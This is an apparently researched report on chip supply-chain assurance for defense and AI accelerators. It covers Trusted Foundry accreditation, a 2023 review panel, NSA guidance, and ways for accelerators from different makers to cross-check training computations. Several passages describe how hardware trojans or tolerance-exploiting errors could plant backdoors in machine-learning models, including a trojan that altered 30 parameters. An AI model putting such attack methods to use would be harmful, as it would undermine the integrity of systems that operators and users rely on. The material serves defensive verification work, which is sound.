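The Pentagon's 2012 rule, DoD Instruction 5200.44, requires accredited suppliers for chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use, but not for ordinary commercial parts. A radar program therefore needs an accredited supplier for its own custom signal-processing chip but not for a standard processor or GPU. The rule also leaves out many of the circuit blocks inside commercial products, and the Pentagon may not know who supplies those blocks.

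Other safeguards apply to commercial parts. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews the supply chain of a system's critical components as one of the protections for them. This review can identify a suspicious supplier, but it doesn't examine the chip. Participants in the 2016 workshop also heard that more than half of the parts the Air Force used to maintain its older equipment came from the gray market, meaning sellers the manufacturer hadn't authorized. Many of those parts were obsolete, so the Air Force could no longer buy them from the original maker.

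### What the 2023 review found

A congressional committee that already leaned toward the data-based method asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the Pentagon's approach. The committee worried that the Pentagon was setting an impossible standard by refusing to plan a transition until somebody proved the new method protected chips at least as well as Trusted Foundry.

Coleman assembled a panel of 27 people from government, universities, defense contractors and the chip industry. They met four times and reached a consensus. The panel was well qualified and included the NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering, but some members worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. Intel, Microsoft and Raytheon, for example, each had a member on the panel and a role in the main pilot of the data-based method.

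The panel concluded that Trusted Foundry primarily protects confidentiality, and that it assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice protects integrity. DMEA describes the program as assuring both. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because vetting staff and tracking wafers makes tampering harder. But the program has no independent test of whether tampering occurred. According to Coleman's slides, it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not subverted the manufacturing process.

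The program also covers only a small part of what the Pentagon buys. Most of the chips in its systems are commercial parts, and the panel described custom chips as a last resort for needs that commercial parts cannot meet. Some custom chips also came from outside the accredited supply chain.

Accreditation also lagged behind the industry. GlobalFoundries received accreditation for its 12-nanometer process on March 31, 2023, and the panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Smaller numbers indicate newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area. The panel thought controls based on people with security clearances were incompatible with the most advanced factories, which are highly automated.

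### Is the factory the safest place?

The panel also rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life. This table shows the stages from design to configuration, when someone loads the chip's settings, keys or software.

| Stage | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
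| Making the masks | Medium-low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium-high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration | High | Depends on the program |

*"Depends on the program" means that the choices of the military program buying the chip matter more than the stage itself.*

The panel wrote that altering an advanced chip or its manufacturing process without detection would be extremely difficult. It recommended that the Pentagon stop prioritizing extra security for masks and wafers and spend more on the other stages. The panel's view conflicts with the Defense Science Board's 2005 warning about foreign factories.

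Good reasons support part of the ranking. Advanced factories measure wafers constantly because small deviations can ruin them, and an outsider or a lone employee would have to get a change past those measurements. A person who tampers with the design can describe the change in code and leave the factory to build it faithfully. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) cites 2007 work at the University of Illinois that proved such changes feasible and developed two general methods for designing malicious processors. Configuration can be even easier to tamper with, since an attacker might only need to change a file.

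The ranking is less reassuring if the foundry is dishonest. The measurements that would reveal tampering belong to the foundry, and its managers could alter the records or set the system to expect the change. The layout contest showed that a small team with the customer's layout can add a trojan to it, and a foundry receives that layout before it makes the masks. If the foundry altered the layout then, every wafer would match the altered masks, and a check for variation between wafers would find nothing unusual.

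The panel had no way to test this. It heard and discussed briefings, some classified, but its published review reports no experiment in which someone tampered with a wafer to see whether the factory would notice. The ratings are therefore expert judgments, and some of the evidence behind them may be secret. The panel also rated the risks with existing safeguards in place. Masks and wafers may look safe partly because earlier programs focused on protecting them, in which case cutting that protection would raise the risk.

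The ranking is most useful to a buyer who trusts the foundry's management and wants to know where an outsider would attack. It is much less reassuring to a buyer who fears that a government could compel the foundry to cooperate. The panel rated the consequences of tampering as high at every stage, so even a small chance of tampering matters.

### Checking the factory's data

The data-based method is called microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Coleman summarizes the difference by saying that Trusted Foundry relies on trusting humans and the newer method on trusting data. Chipmakers already record a great deal about each batch in order to find defects. Independent reviewers would use the same records to look for signs of tampering:

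- an unexplained delay, which could have given somebody time to alter a batch
- a batch that went through different steps from the others
- more chips than the customer ordered, which could mean that somebody is making copies to sell or study
- differences between the design the customer approved and the layout that went to the factory

Reviewers can apply data checks to factories whose staff have no clearances, so the method suits the commercial processes that Trusted Foundry doesn't cover. It does not satisfy the legal rules on who may see classified or export-controlled information. The panel therefore recommended using both methods, with data checks for integrity and Trusted Foundry for secrecy. It also thought the data checks would add little at older factories, which have less automation and so fewer records.

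The method depends on the foundry's cooperation and honest records. Reviewers could make falsification harder by comparing records from several sources, but a foundry that controlled all of those sources could still present a consistent false account.

#### The GPS chip that needed an exception

The idea grew out of a program to build a chip for military GPS receivers, which use an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or imitate. The chip had to be small and use little power, and no accredited factory had a process that could meet the requirements. The Pentagon refused to exempt the program from the rule.

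The program's managers then proposed alternative safeguards, which they worked out with DARPA, Sandia National Laboratories and others. The Pentagon approved these as a pilot. The managers also argued that arms-export rules should not apply to the chip if it left the factory without military features, which would be added later. The State Department agreed that the chips were not export-controlled as manufactured. Getting access to the process took more than two years.

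This approach leaves the factory with less to steal, but it makes the later step of loading the military features more important, and the panel rated configuration as a high risk to integrity. The managers required suppliers to hand over all the design information, but licensing restrictions kept some circuit blocks out of the files, so government engineers could not fully rebuild the design to check it.

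#### The RAMP pilot

Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) tested the method on three chips. Microsoft led the project and provided the cloud system engineers used to design the chips. BAE Systems supplied designs for a spacecraft processor and a chip that combined analog and digital circuits, and Raytheon supplied the design for a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the chips with its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third with its 12-nanometer process. The teams used three different sets of design tools.

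Design began in November 2021, and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023. Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data that the government requested. The companies already collected almost all of it, apart from the country of origin. The review of the design data uncovered previously undetected inconsistencies, gaps and vulnerabilities.

Sharing the data was harder than collecting it. Companies submitted it in different formats, often by hand, and some vendors allowed only named individuals to see it. Some makers of design software required a nondisclosure agreement before reviewers could see the output of their tools. The panel thought this arrangement would be difficult to extend to many more chips. The Pentagon had also assigned the equivalent of only about four full-time people to its pilot programs.

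RAMP was a limited test of security. It covered only the lowest of three assurance levels and stopped when the wafers left the factory, so it left out packaging and the testing of finished chips, which the panel rated as much riskier than making wafers. Reviewers were still analyzing the manufacturing data when the panel finished its work. Two red teams briefed the panel, but the review does not report that anyone secretly altered one of the chips, as DARPA's testers did in TRUST, to see whether the data would reveal the change.

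#### Can anyone quantify assurance?

The panel called "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer because it thought nobody could measure assurance. It defined assurance as confidence that a part will do its job and nothing else, without exposing protected information. Evidence can still justify more or less confidence.

A calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that one batch in 10,000 has been sabotaged, that a data check catches 90% of sabotaged batches, and that it wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. A batch that passes the check has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being sabotaged. If the starting figure is one in 100, a batch that passes has about a 1 in 980 chance. The same check gives answers about 100 times apart, and nobody knows which starting figure is right, because an attacker decides how often to strike. (All of these rates are invented.)

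The panel is right that no foundry record can supply that starting figure, but the other two rates can be measured. Engineers could tamper with some test batches, leave others alone, and count how many tampered batches the reviewers caught and how many untouched ones they flagged by mistake. The results would not show how likely a particular chip is to be safe, but they would let the Pentagon compare one check with another. Without such tests, the Pentagon has no measured evidence that examining factory data detects sabotage.

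The panel recommended assurance cases instead of a score. An assurance case is a written argument that states a claim about a chip, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Safety engineers use similar documents. A reviewer can challenge a specific assumption, for example that a factory's records are genuine. Because there is no failure rate to rely on, an official must decide whether the argument is good enough.

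### The rules since 2025

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (June 2025), lets the department's branches and agencies meet their needs for chips through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or another risk-based method that the head of the organization approves. For custom chips, they must still use accredited suppliers when these are available.

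The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence and data. This is close to what the panel recommended, though the instruction does not use the word "quantifiable". The evidence includes test results, a chip's security features, the handling of licensed circuit blocks and the use of an accredited supplier. The instruction sets no minimum amount of evidence, so two organizations could reach different decisions about the same chip.

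The NSA has published more detailed guidance. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports on custom chips, both dated August 25, 2026. One catalogs threats, and the other recommends protections for chips at the lowest assurance level. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalog has 18 categories of attack, and the NSA plans reports for the other two levels. The NSA had already issued guidance for FPGAs at all three levels.

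The level depends on how much damage a system's failure would do to the country and how important the chip is to that system. The lowest level covers cases in which a failure could meaningfully reduce a government capability but essential operations could continue. The reports rate each attack partly on how much access, technology and money it takes. Another factor is the attacker's ability to choose the attack's target, effect and timing, as described in Jamison (2026), *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*. A change that might land in any of a million chips and have an unpredictable effect is less useful to an attacker than one that disables a particular missile.

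According to a published account by Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, the new guidance says programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should do extra checks if any part of the work takes place elsewhere. The guidance mainly covers packages that contain one chip. Packages with several chips and chips stacked in three dimensions are outside its scope, though some of the advice may still apply to them. Software running on the chip is also outside the scope.

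These limits matter for AI hardware because a modern accelerator combines large processor chips with stacks of memory in one package and is usually a commercial product. The three levels in the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) apply to fully custom circuits and to chips with reprogrammable logic. A company that designs its own accelerator could follow much of the advice, but a buyer of finished GPUs would have little control over the stages it covers.

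### Could an accredited factory make a frontier accelerator?

GlobalFoundries' 2023 accreditation falls far short of what a frontier accelerator needs. Nvidia's 2017 V100 accelerator, which TSMC made with a 12-nanometer process, shows roughly what such a process can do. It had about 21 billion transistors on a chip close to the largest that manufacturing equipment could print. Matching the 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell at 12 nanometers would take about ten chips of that size, and they would use much more power than Blackwell for the same work.

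The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, the Pentagon can have trusted chips or the most advanced chips, but no chip that is both. It cites industry figures showing that no American factory had capacity for processes below 10 nanometers in 2022. In 2006, Pentagon advisers had predicted that American manufacturing could meet military needs for another 10 to 20 years.

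Intel is the most likely candidate to close the gap. In July 2026 it announced it had completed RAMP-C, a follow-on to RAMP. RAMP-C began in 2021 and gave defense contractors access to Intel 18A, the company's most advanced process, which they used to make and test early prototypes of military products. Intel says these customers can now move to Secure Enclave, a program to mass-produce advanced chips for the government. According to the National Academies, Nvidia took part in an earlier stage of RAMP-C.

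Intel describes the 18A factories as a trusted domestic source, but its announcement does not mention DMEA accreditation. The Pentagon could still use the chips under the 2025 instruction by relying on evidence-based assurance. DMEA updates its list of accredited suppliers, so it could later accredit an advanced process, but the public record does not show that it has.

Accrediting Intel's factory would also cover only part of an accelerator. The memory stacks come from other companies and could be untrusted. So could the plant that assembles them and the processor into one package. The 2023 panel rated packaging as one of the stages most open to tampering.

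## Could accelerators from different makers check each other's training work?

Accelerators from different makers could probably check a sample of each other's training work, but they would not catch every error. Chips of different designs give slightly different answers even when both work correctly, and a check loose enough to allow those differences can also miss a small deliberate error. The closest experiments compared Nvidia chips with one another or with ordinary processors, so there is little evidence yet about pairing chips from different makers, such as Nvidia and Google.

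### How different are today's accelerators?

The 777's three processors had different designers and compilers, and probably came from different factories. The table compares the designers, compilers and factories of four accelerators that were on the market at the start of 2026.

| | Nvidia Blackwell | AMD Instinct MI350 | Google Ironwood TPU | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | AMD | Google, with Broadcom | Amazon's Annapurna Labs |
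| Compiler | CUDA tools, which build on LLVM | ROCm tools, which build on LLVM | XLA | Neuron, which takes its input from XLA |
| Foundry | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Memory | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM3E |
| Packaging | TSMC's CoWoS | TSMC's CoWoS | TSMC's CoWoS | TSMC's CoWoS |
| Network | NVLink, plus InfiniBand or Ethernet | Infinity Fabric, plus Ethernet | Google's own links and optical switches | NeuronLink, plus Ethernet |

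*Google and Amazon disclose less than Nvidia and AMD about who makes their chips, so some of their entries, especially for packaging, rest on industry reports.*

The designs are clearly dissimilar enough. Google's TPU multiplies matrices in large grids of simple units, while Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs spread the work over thousands of small cores. A flaw in one company's multiplier is therefore unlikely to appear in another's.

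The compilers are less separate. Nvidia and AMD both use LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers, and Amazon's tools depend on part of XLA, which began at Google. A buyer who wanted the widest separation would therefore pair Nvidia or AMD with Google or Amazon. Chips from all four makers also run training programs written in the same few frameworks, such as PyTorch and JAX, so an error in the training program would reach every chip.

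Below the compiler, the four chips have almost everything in common. TSMC makes the processors and mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An insider at TSMC could reach all four designs. Checking one maker's accelerator against another's is therefore a good way to find design errors but a less reliable way to find tampering at the foundry.

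### Why two sound chips disagree

Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of bits and round whatever does not fit. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps about three significant digits. Near 65,504, its largest value, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16 can get either 1 or 0, depending on the order, and both answers follow the rules of the format. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

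Multiplying matrices involves a huge number of sums like this one. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that GPUs add in different orders because each GPU divides an operation among thousands of threads. How it divides the work depends on its number of cores and memory size.

Even two generations of chips from the same maker can give different results for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues fed Nvidia chips carefully chosen numbers to work out how their matrix units add. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, adds the first eight of 16 products and then the other eight. Hopper, the next data-center generation, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision. Badash and colleagues also report a short FP16 calculation that gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. This result is puzzling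 because they find elsewhere that those two chips add in the same way, but the difference between Ampere and Hopper doesn't depend on it.

Small differences matter more in training than in flight control. A flight computer works largely from fresh sensor readings, whereas each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights of the three copies moved steadily further apart. Models trained on different GPU types can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions.

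Comparing two finished models would therefore reveal little. The checker has to start from the same weights as the original chip, repeat one step or part of a step, and compare the results. Even then the results will differ slightly, so the checker must either make the two chips calculate identically or decide how much difference to accept.

### Making the arithmetic identical

Researchers have found three ways to make different chips agree to the last bit.

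Srivastava and colleagues calculate in a more precise format than they need and then round. Rounding removes most of the differences between chips, but results close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one chip gets 0.1249999 and another gets 0.1250001, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The company doing the training therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

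The log lets a dishonest trainer choose among slightly different models that would all pass the audit. With 20 close cases, there could be about a million of them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice is too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version still comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that the differences between these models are smaller than those caused by shuffling the training data, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

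The second method is to do the additions in the same order on every chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. This slows training, because the hardware can no longer divide the work in the way that suits it best. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a smaller and older GPU. RepOps works in a 32-bit format, although companies usually train large models in 16-bit or smaller formats. So far, it ensures matching results only for programs that run on a single GPU.

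In the third method, the accelerator runs unchanged and the checker imitates it. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the GPU's exactly in all 100,000 random tests. The GPU loses no speed, and the checker can be a processor from another company. But the program is slow and does not yet cover a whole model, and other makers' accelerators would need their own versions.

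The comparison could also miss a consistent design flaw in the GPU. The imitation is based on tests of the GPU's behavior, so such a flaw could be mistaken for normal rounding and copied. A trojan that stayed dormant during those tests would not be copied, and the comparison could expose it when it acted.

#### Settling a dispute between two chips

Arun and colleagues settle a disagreement between two copies without a third one by adding a referee, a small trusted computer that could not train the model itself. Two companies train the same model separately and save a fingerprint of the weights at intervals. If the final fingerprints differ, the referee finds the cause:

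1. The two companies send their saved fingerprints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. They retrain the stretch before that point, saving fingerprints more often. They repeat this until they reach the first training step on which they disagree.
3. They send a fingerprint for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation with different results.
4. The referee checks that operation, recalculating it if necessary, and accepts the company that got it right.

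If the companies save 20 fingerprints at each level, the search repeats less than 6% of the training. Unlike the majority rule for sabotaged lanes, this method needs only one honest company, however many dishonest ones take part, because the referee doesn't count votes. But it relies on the referee being sound and on the companies' answers differing. If both companies use chips with the same trojan, their answers match and the referee has nothing to settle, so they would need different chips.

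### Accepting a tolerance

The alternative is to let each chip calculate in its own way and accept any answer that is close enough. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, tested this for inference, which means running a finished model. They measured how much results from four types of Nvidia GPU normally differ after each operation, and used those measurements as the limits for accepting an answer. The results typically differed by between one part in a million and one part in 100,000.

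They then played the attacker. Their program added small errors after many operations, kept each one within the limit, and adjusted them to push the model toward a wrong answer. The results depended heavily on how the limits were set:

| Limit on the error in each operation | Highest success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Measured differences between GPUs | 0% |
| Measured differences, loosened threefold | 0% |
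| Theoretical limit that assumes errors partly cancel | 2.4% (Qwen3-8B, a language model) |
| Theoretical limit for the worst case | 58.6% (BERT-large, an older language model) |

For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. They also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model.

The 0% success rate is encouraging, but it was measured against one kind of attack on three models, using four Nvidia GPUs. Results from different makers' chips probably differ more, which would require wider limits. An attacker who corrupts training also has more time than one who corrupts a single answer.

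A limit on the error in each training step can still allow a large total error. Suppose each step can be wrong by at most d, and honest errors point in random directions. After 10,000 steps, honest errors would typically add up to about 100d, because most of them cancel. An attacker who always pushed in the same direction could reach 10,000d without exceeding the limit on any step. Training might correct some of that drift, and nobody has shown that such a push could plant a useful backdoor.

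The checker could look for a consistent bias in the differences, but uncompromised chips can produce that too. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's matrix units drop extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which makes both positive and negative results slightly too close to zero. A checker that rounds to the nearest value would detect a steady difference from an uncompromised Nvidia chip, so it would need to account for the arithmetic of both designs.

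### A trojan that changed 30 numbers

A harmful change to a model can be very small. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The trojan made a traffic-sign recognition model running on the accelerator read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered about 6% of the image.

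The trojan changed 30 of the model's parameters, or 0.069% of them, and made the circuit 0.24% larger without slowing it down. The copy of the model stored outside the chip remained correct, so checking that copy would not have revealed the trojan. The model still gave the right answer for images without the pattern.

A second maker's accelerator would have had a good chance of exposing this trojan, depending on what the two chips compared. Comparing only their final answers would have exposed it only when they processed a sign with the pattern. Comparing the results of each layer could have exposed it on ordinary images too, if the effect of the 30 wrong parameters exceeded the tolerance.

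The experiment used a small model and did not involve training. The attacker also needed access to the design before manufacture and to the device after delivery, which Warnecke and colleagues consider within reach of governments and multinational companies. The experiment shows that a tiny change can be enough, but it provides little evidence of how hard the attack would be on a chip with 200 billion transistors. In training, a wrong gradient would alter the weights, and the damage would remain after the owner replaced the chip.

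### Chips that fail without warning

Operators already have reason to check their accelerators because some chips produce wrong results without raising any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. These errors provide the best available evidence of how often accelerators give wrong answers, although they are accidental rather than deliberate.

According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's six interruptions were about 1.4% of its unexpected interruptions (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). Its rate was roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

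The newest large count comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes Aegis, a system for detecting corruption during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 13 faulty GPUs and 18 incidents, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. That is about twice Meta's rate, which is not surprising because Meta counted only incidents that stopped the job. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have slightly more than one incident a day.

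These faults are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. The errors appeared only when the numbers were within certain ranges. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Some failed every time they repeated the work that had exposed the fault, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation.

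Standard tests miss many bad chips. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of them, while Lei and colleagues say that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds about 70%, and so misses about 30%. The two figures may describe different tests.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao injected faults while training language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. They found that a fault in one calculation could seriously corrupt the training, depending on which bit it changed and where. On a real cluster, Lei and colleagues saw one faulty GPU among about 10,000 cause sudden jumps in the model's error.

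Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance find faulty hardware by splitting the cluster in half, giving both halves the same data and comparing the results bit for bit. Making training exactly repeatable changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, while RepOps slowed an A100 by 67%. The gap is so large because ByteDance only needed matching results from identical chips, whereas RepOps has to produce them on different kinds of chip.

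Exact comparison is therefore much easier between copies of one chip than between different chips, but the copies share any trojan in the design, which different chips might not. ByteDance's method is suited to catching a chip that has worn out or left the factory with a defect.

### Three kinds of accelerator at Anthropic

Anthropic has experience operating several chip designs at once, because it runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In September 2025 it published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected TPUs.

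In one of the TPU faults, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so a person writing in English might receive a few Thai or Chinese characters. The other came from the XLA compiler. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next word in a 16-bit format, but the compiler moved some of those operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two parts of the program could then calculate different words as the most likely. While fixing this, engineers exposed a separate compiler bug that sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings.

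Using three kinds of accelerator limited the spread of these two faults, because they did not affect requests that went to GPUs or Trainium chips. The complaints were still hard to trace to one cause because, Anthropic wrote, each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's checks before release relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments. Sending the same requests to two platforms and comparing the probabilities with a tight enough tolerance might have exposed the compiler bug sooner.

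These faults occurred while Anthropic was serving finished models, not training them. They still matter for training, because a company using one kind of accelerator to check another would have to keep two versions of its software equally correct. Many of the early alarms would probably come from its own mistakes.

### Checking a sample of the work

Repeating a random sample of the work is much cheaper than doing everything three times. If an operator rechecks 1% of training steps and a fault affects n steps, the chance of catching it is

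1 − 0.99ⁿ

This assumes the recheck always detects a wrong result. A fault that affects 100 steps has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that affects 500 steps has a 99% chance, but a fault in a single step has only a 1% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a worn-out chip that keeps making errors, but it will probably miss an attacker who needs to corrupt only one step.

The operator can do better with the same amount of rechecking by sampling chips as well as steps. Suppose the cluster has 16,000 accelerators and the operator rechecks the work of 160 of them, chosen at random, at every step.

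| Fault | Rechecking 1% of steps in full | Rechecking 1% of chips at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, one step | 1% | 1% |
| One chip, 100 steps | 63% | 63% |
| Every chip, one step | 1% | Almost 100% |

The last row matters for a trojan in the design because every copy of the chip may respond to the same trigger. An attacker could avoid discovery by making only a few chips misbehave, but each chip would then need a mechanism to determine whether it should misbehave, and averaging gradients would dilute the error.

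The operator has to choose unpredictably which work to recheck, and only after the chips have reported their results. Otherwise a trojan could behave well only on the work that would be checked. To repeat one chip's work, the checker needs the starting weights, the data and any partial results the chip received from its neighbors. The checking chips can then read the weights, which gives a second maker's trojan a chance to leak them.

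Exact comparison loses much of the saving from rechecking only a sample of steps. Nobody knows in advance which steps will be sampled, so every step has to use the reproducible arithmetic. With RepOps on an A100, rechecking 1% of the work would add 69% to the computing time, nearly all of it from slowing down the other 99%. Comparison within a tolerance would add about 1%.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

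Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than calculating it. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r.

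For example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose that the accelerator returns [19 22; 43 51], with one wrong number.

1. Pick r = (0, 1).
2. B times r is (6, 8).
3. A times (6, 8) is (22, 50).
4. The accelerator's C times r is (22, 51), which does not match, so the answer is wrong.

If r had been (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the check would have missed the error. Two of the four possible choices of r catch it. Freivalds proved that a random r catches a wrong product at least half the time, so the chance that 20 random choices all miss it is less than one in a million.

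For n-by-n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary method of calculating the product takes n³. When n is 4,096, one check takes about 1/1,365 as many multiplications as the ordinary method, and 20 checks take about 1.5% as many.

Aegis includes a related check that uses a fixed list of ones instead of a random list. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker who knows the list can choose errors that cancel. If the accelerator returned [20 21; 43 50], the first row would still add up to 41 and the answer would pass the fixed check. The random choice r = (1, 0) would catch the error, because 20 does not equal 19. As with sampling, the operator would have to pick r after the accelerator had committed to its answer.

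Rounding is a problem here too, because Freivalds's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. In the 16-bit formats used for training, the two sides of the check differ slightly even when the chip is sound. Lei and colleagues report that this causes too many false alarms in older versions of the check. Aegis uses the more precise totals that a GPU keeps internally, and repeats only the suspicious calculations to confirm an error. All of its checks together slowed training by 0.86%. A deliberate error could still be too small to count as suspicious.

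Aegis also runs on the same GPUs that it checks. A trojan could in principle falsify both the result and the check, so an operator worried about sabotage would want to run the check on another maker's chip. But moving the data to that chip can take longer than the multiplication itself. Three matrices of 4,096 rows and columns take up about 100 megabytes in a 16-bit format. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 0.14 milliseconds to multiply two of them, while a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second needs about 1 millisecond to move all three. The checker would often have its own copy of the weights, which reduces the traffic, but checking every product on a separate chip would still be slow, so checking a sample is more practical.

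The test covers only matrix products. Zheng and colleagues found that the units for more complicated mathematical functions failed more often than the matrix units, so an operator would still have to recalculate a sample of the other operations.

### What each check costs

| Method | Computing needed (ordinary training = 1) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three full copies on different chips, compared within a tolerance | 3 | Errors inside the tolerance |
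| Trainer and auditor with logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 2.5 to 3.1 | Manipulation of the rounding log |
| Two full copies with a referee (Arun and colleagues) | 3.3 on an A100, 9.5 on a T4 | The same wrong answer from both |
| 1% sample with reproducible arithmetic | 1.69 on an A100 | Brief faults |
| 1% sample compared within a tolerance | 1.01 | Brief faults, and errors inside the tolerance |
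| Aegis, on the same chips | 1.009 | Trojans and design errors |

*The referee and sampling rows are calculated from the published slowdowns. They leave out storage, networking and the cost of writing the software.*

On an A100, running two copies with a referee takes more computing than running three ordinary copies, because reproducible arithmetic slows both copies. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites SpareTrain, a form of full duplication meant to protect training from faults with less overhead than running everything twice. A company could instead prove mathematically that it did the calculation correctly, without a second copy, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself.

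Rechecking 1% of the work of a 16,000-accelerator cluster, and accepting results that agree within a tolerance, would take about 160 accelerators of similar speed from another maker. These would add little to the cluster's cost. Engineering would probably cost more, because engineers would have to make the training program run correctly on a second platform and measure how much sound chips from the two makers normally disagree.

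## Which parts of a cluster could be built like a flight computer?

An operator could build the small supervisory parts of a cluster like a flight computer. These parts guard keys, check saved copies of the model, control start-up and approve some of the data that leaves the cluster. Their work needs so little computing that running it on three differently built units would add little to the hardware bill. Training needs too much computing for this approach, and its results vary too much from one chip design to another.

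### What made the 777's approach affordable

The 777's flight computers did one small job over and over. Lala and Harper (1994) write in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* that computers of this kind must deliver correct commands every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Ordinary processors of the time could do that, so running the calculation nine times added only a few boxes to a very expensive airplane.

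Boeing still had to economize. According to Lala and Harper, Boeing first planned to use 12 processors, with a different type in each computer, but cut this to nine during development. They also warn that early designers could easily build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer, because they overlooked how the copies would stay in step and agree.

Checking whether redundant units agree is easier when the working ones give identical answers. The F-16 fighter has four loosely synchronized channels whose outputs match only approximately, and its engineers struggled to decide how much difference to tolerate.

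A cluster function therefore suits this treatment if it meets four conditions:

1. The program is small enough to write, test and inspect several times.
2. Sound units produce exactly the same output.
3. The data rate is low enough for modest processors.
4. The work can wait while the units compare results.

| Function | Small program | Exact outputs | Low data rate | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
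| Guarding keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking saved copies of the model | Yes | Yes | No, but there is time | Yes |
| Checking start-up software, switching power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approving files that leave the cluster | If the rules are fixed | If the rules are fixed | If the operator limits traffic | Usually |
| Approving live answers to customers | No | No | No | Very little |
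| Training arithmetic | No | Not across designs | No | Only for sampled checks |

The part of a cluster that handles cryptographic keys is the best fit for a flight computer's design, because a typical key is only 256 bits long and an operation with it has one right answer. Each unit should hold only a share of the key, as in Myst.

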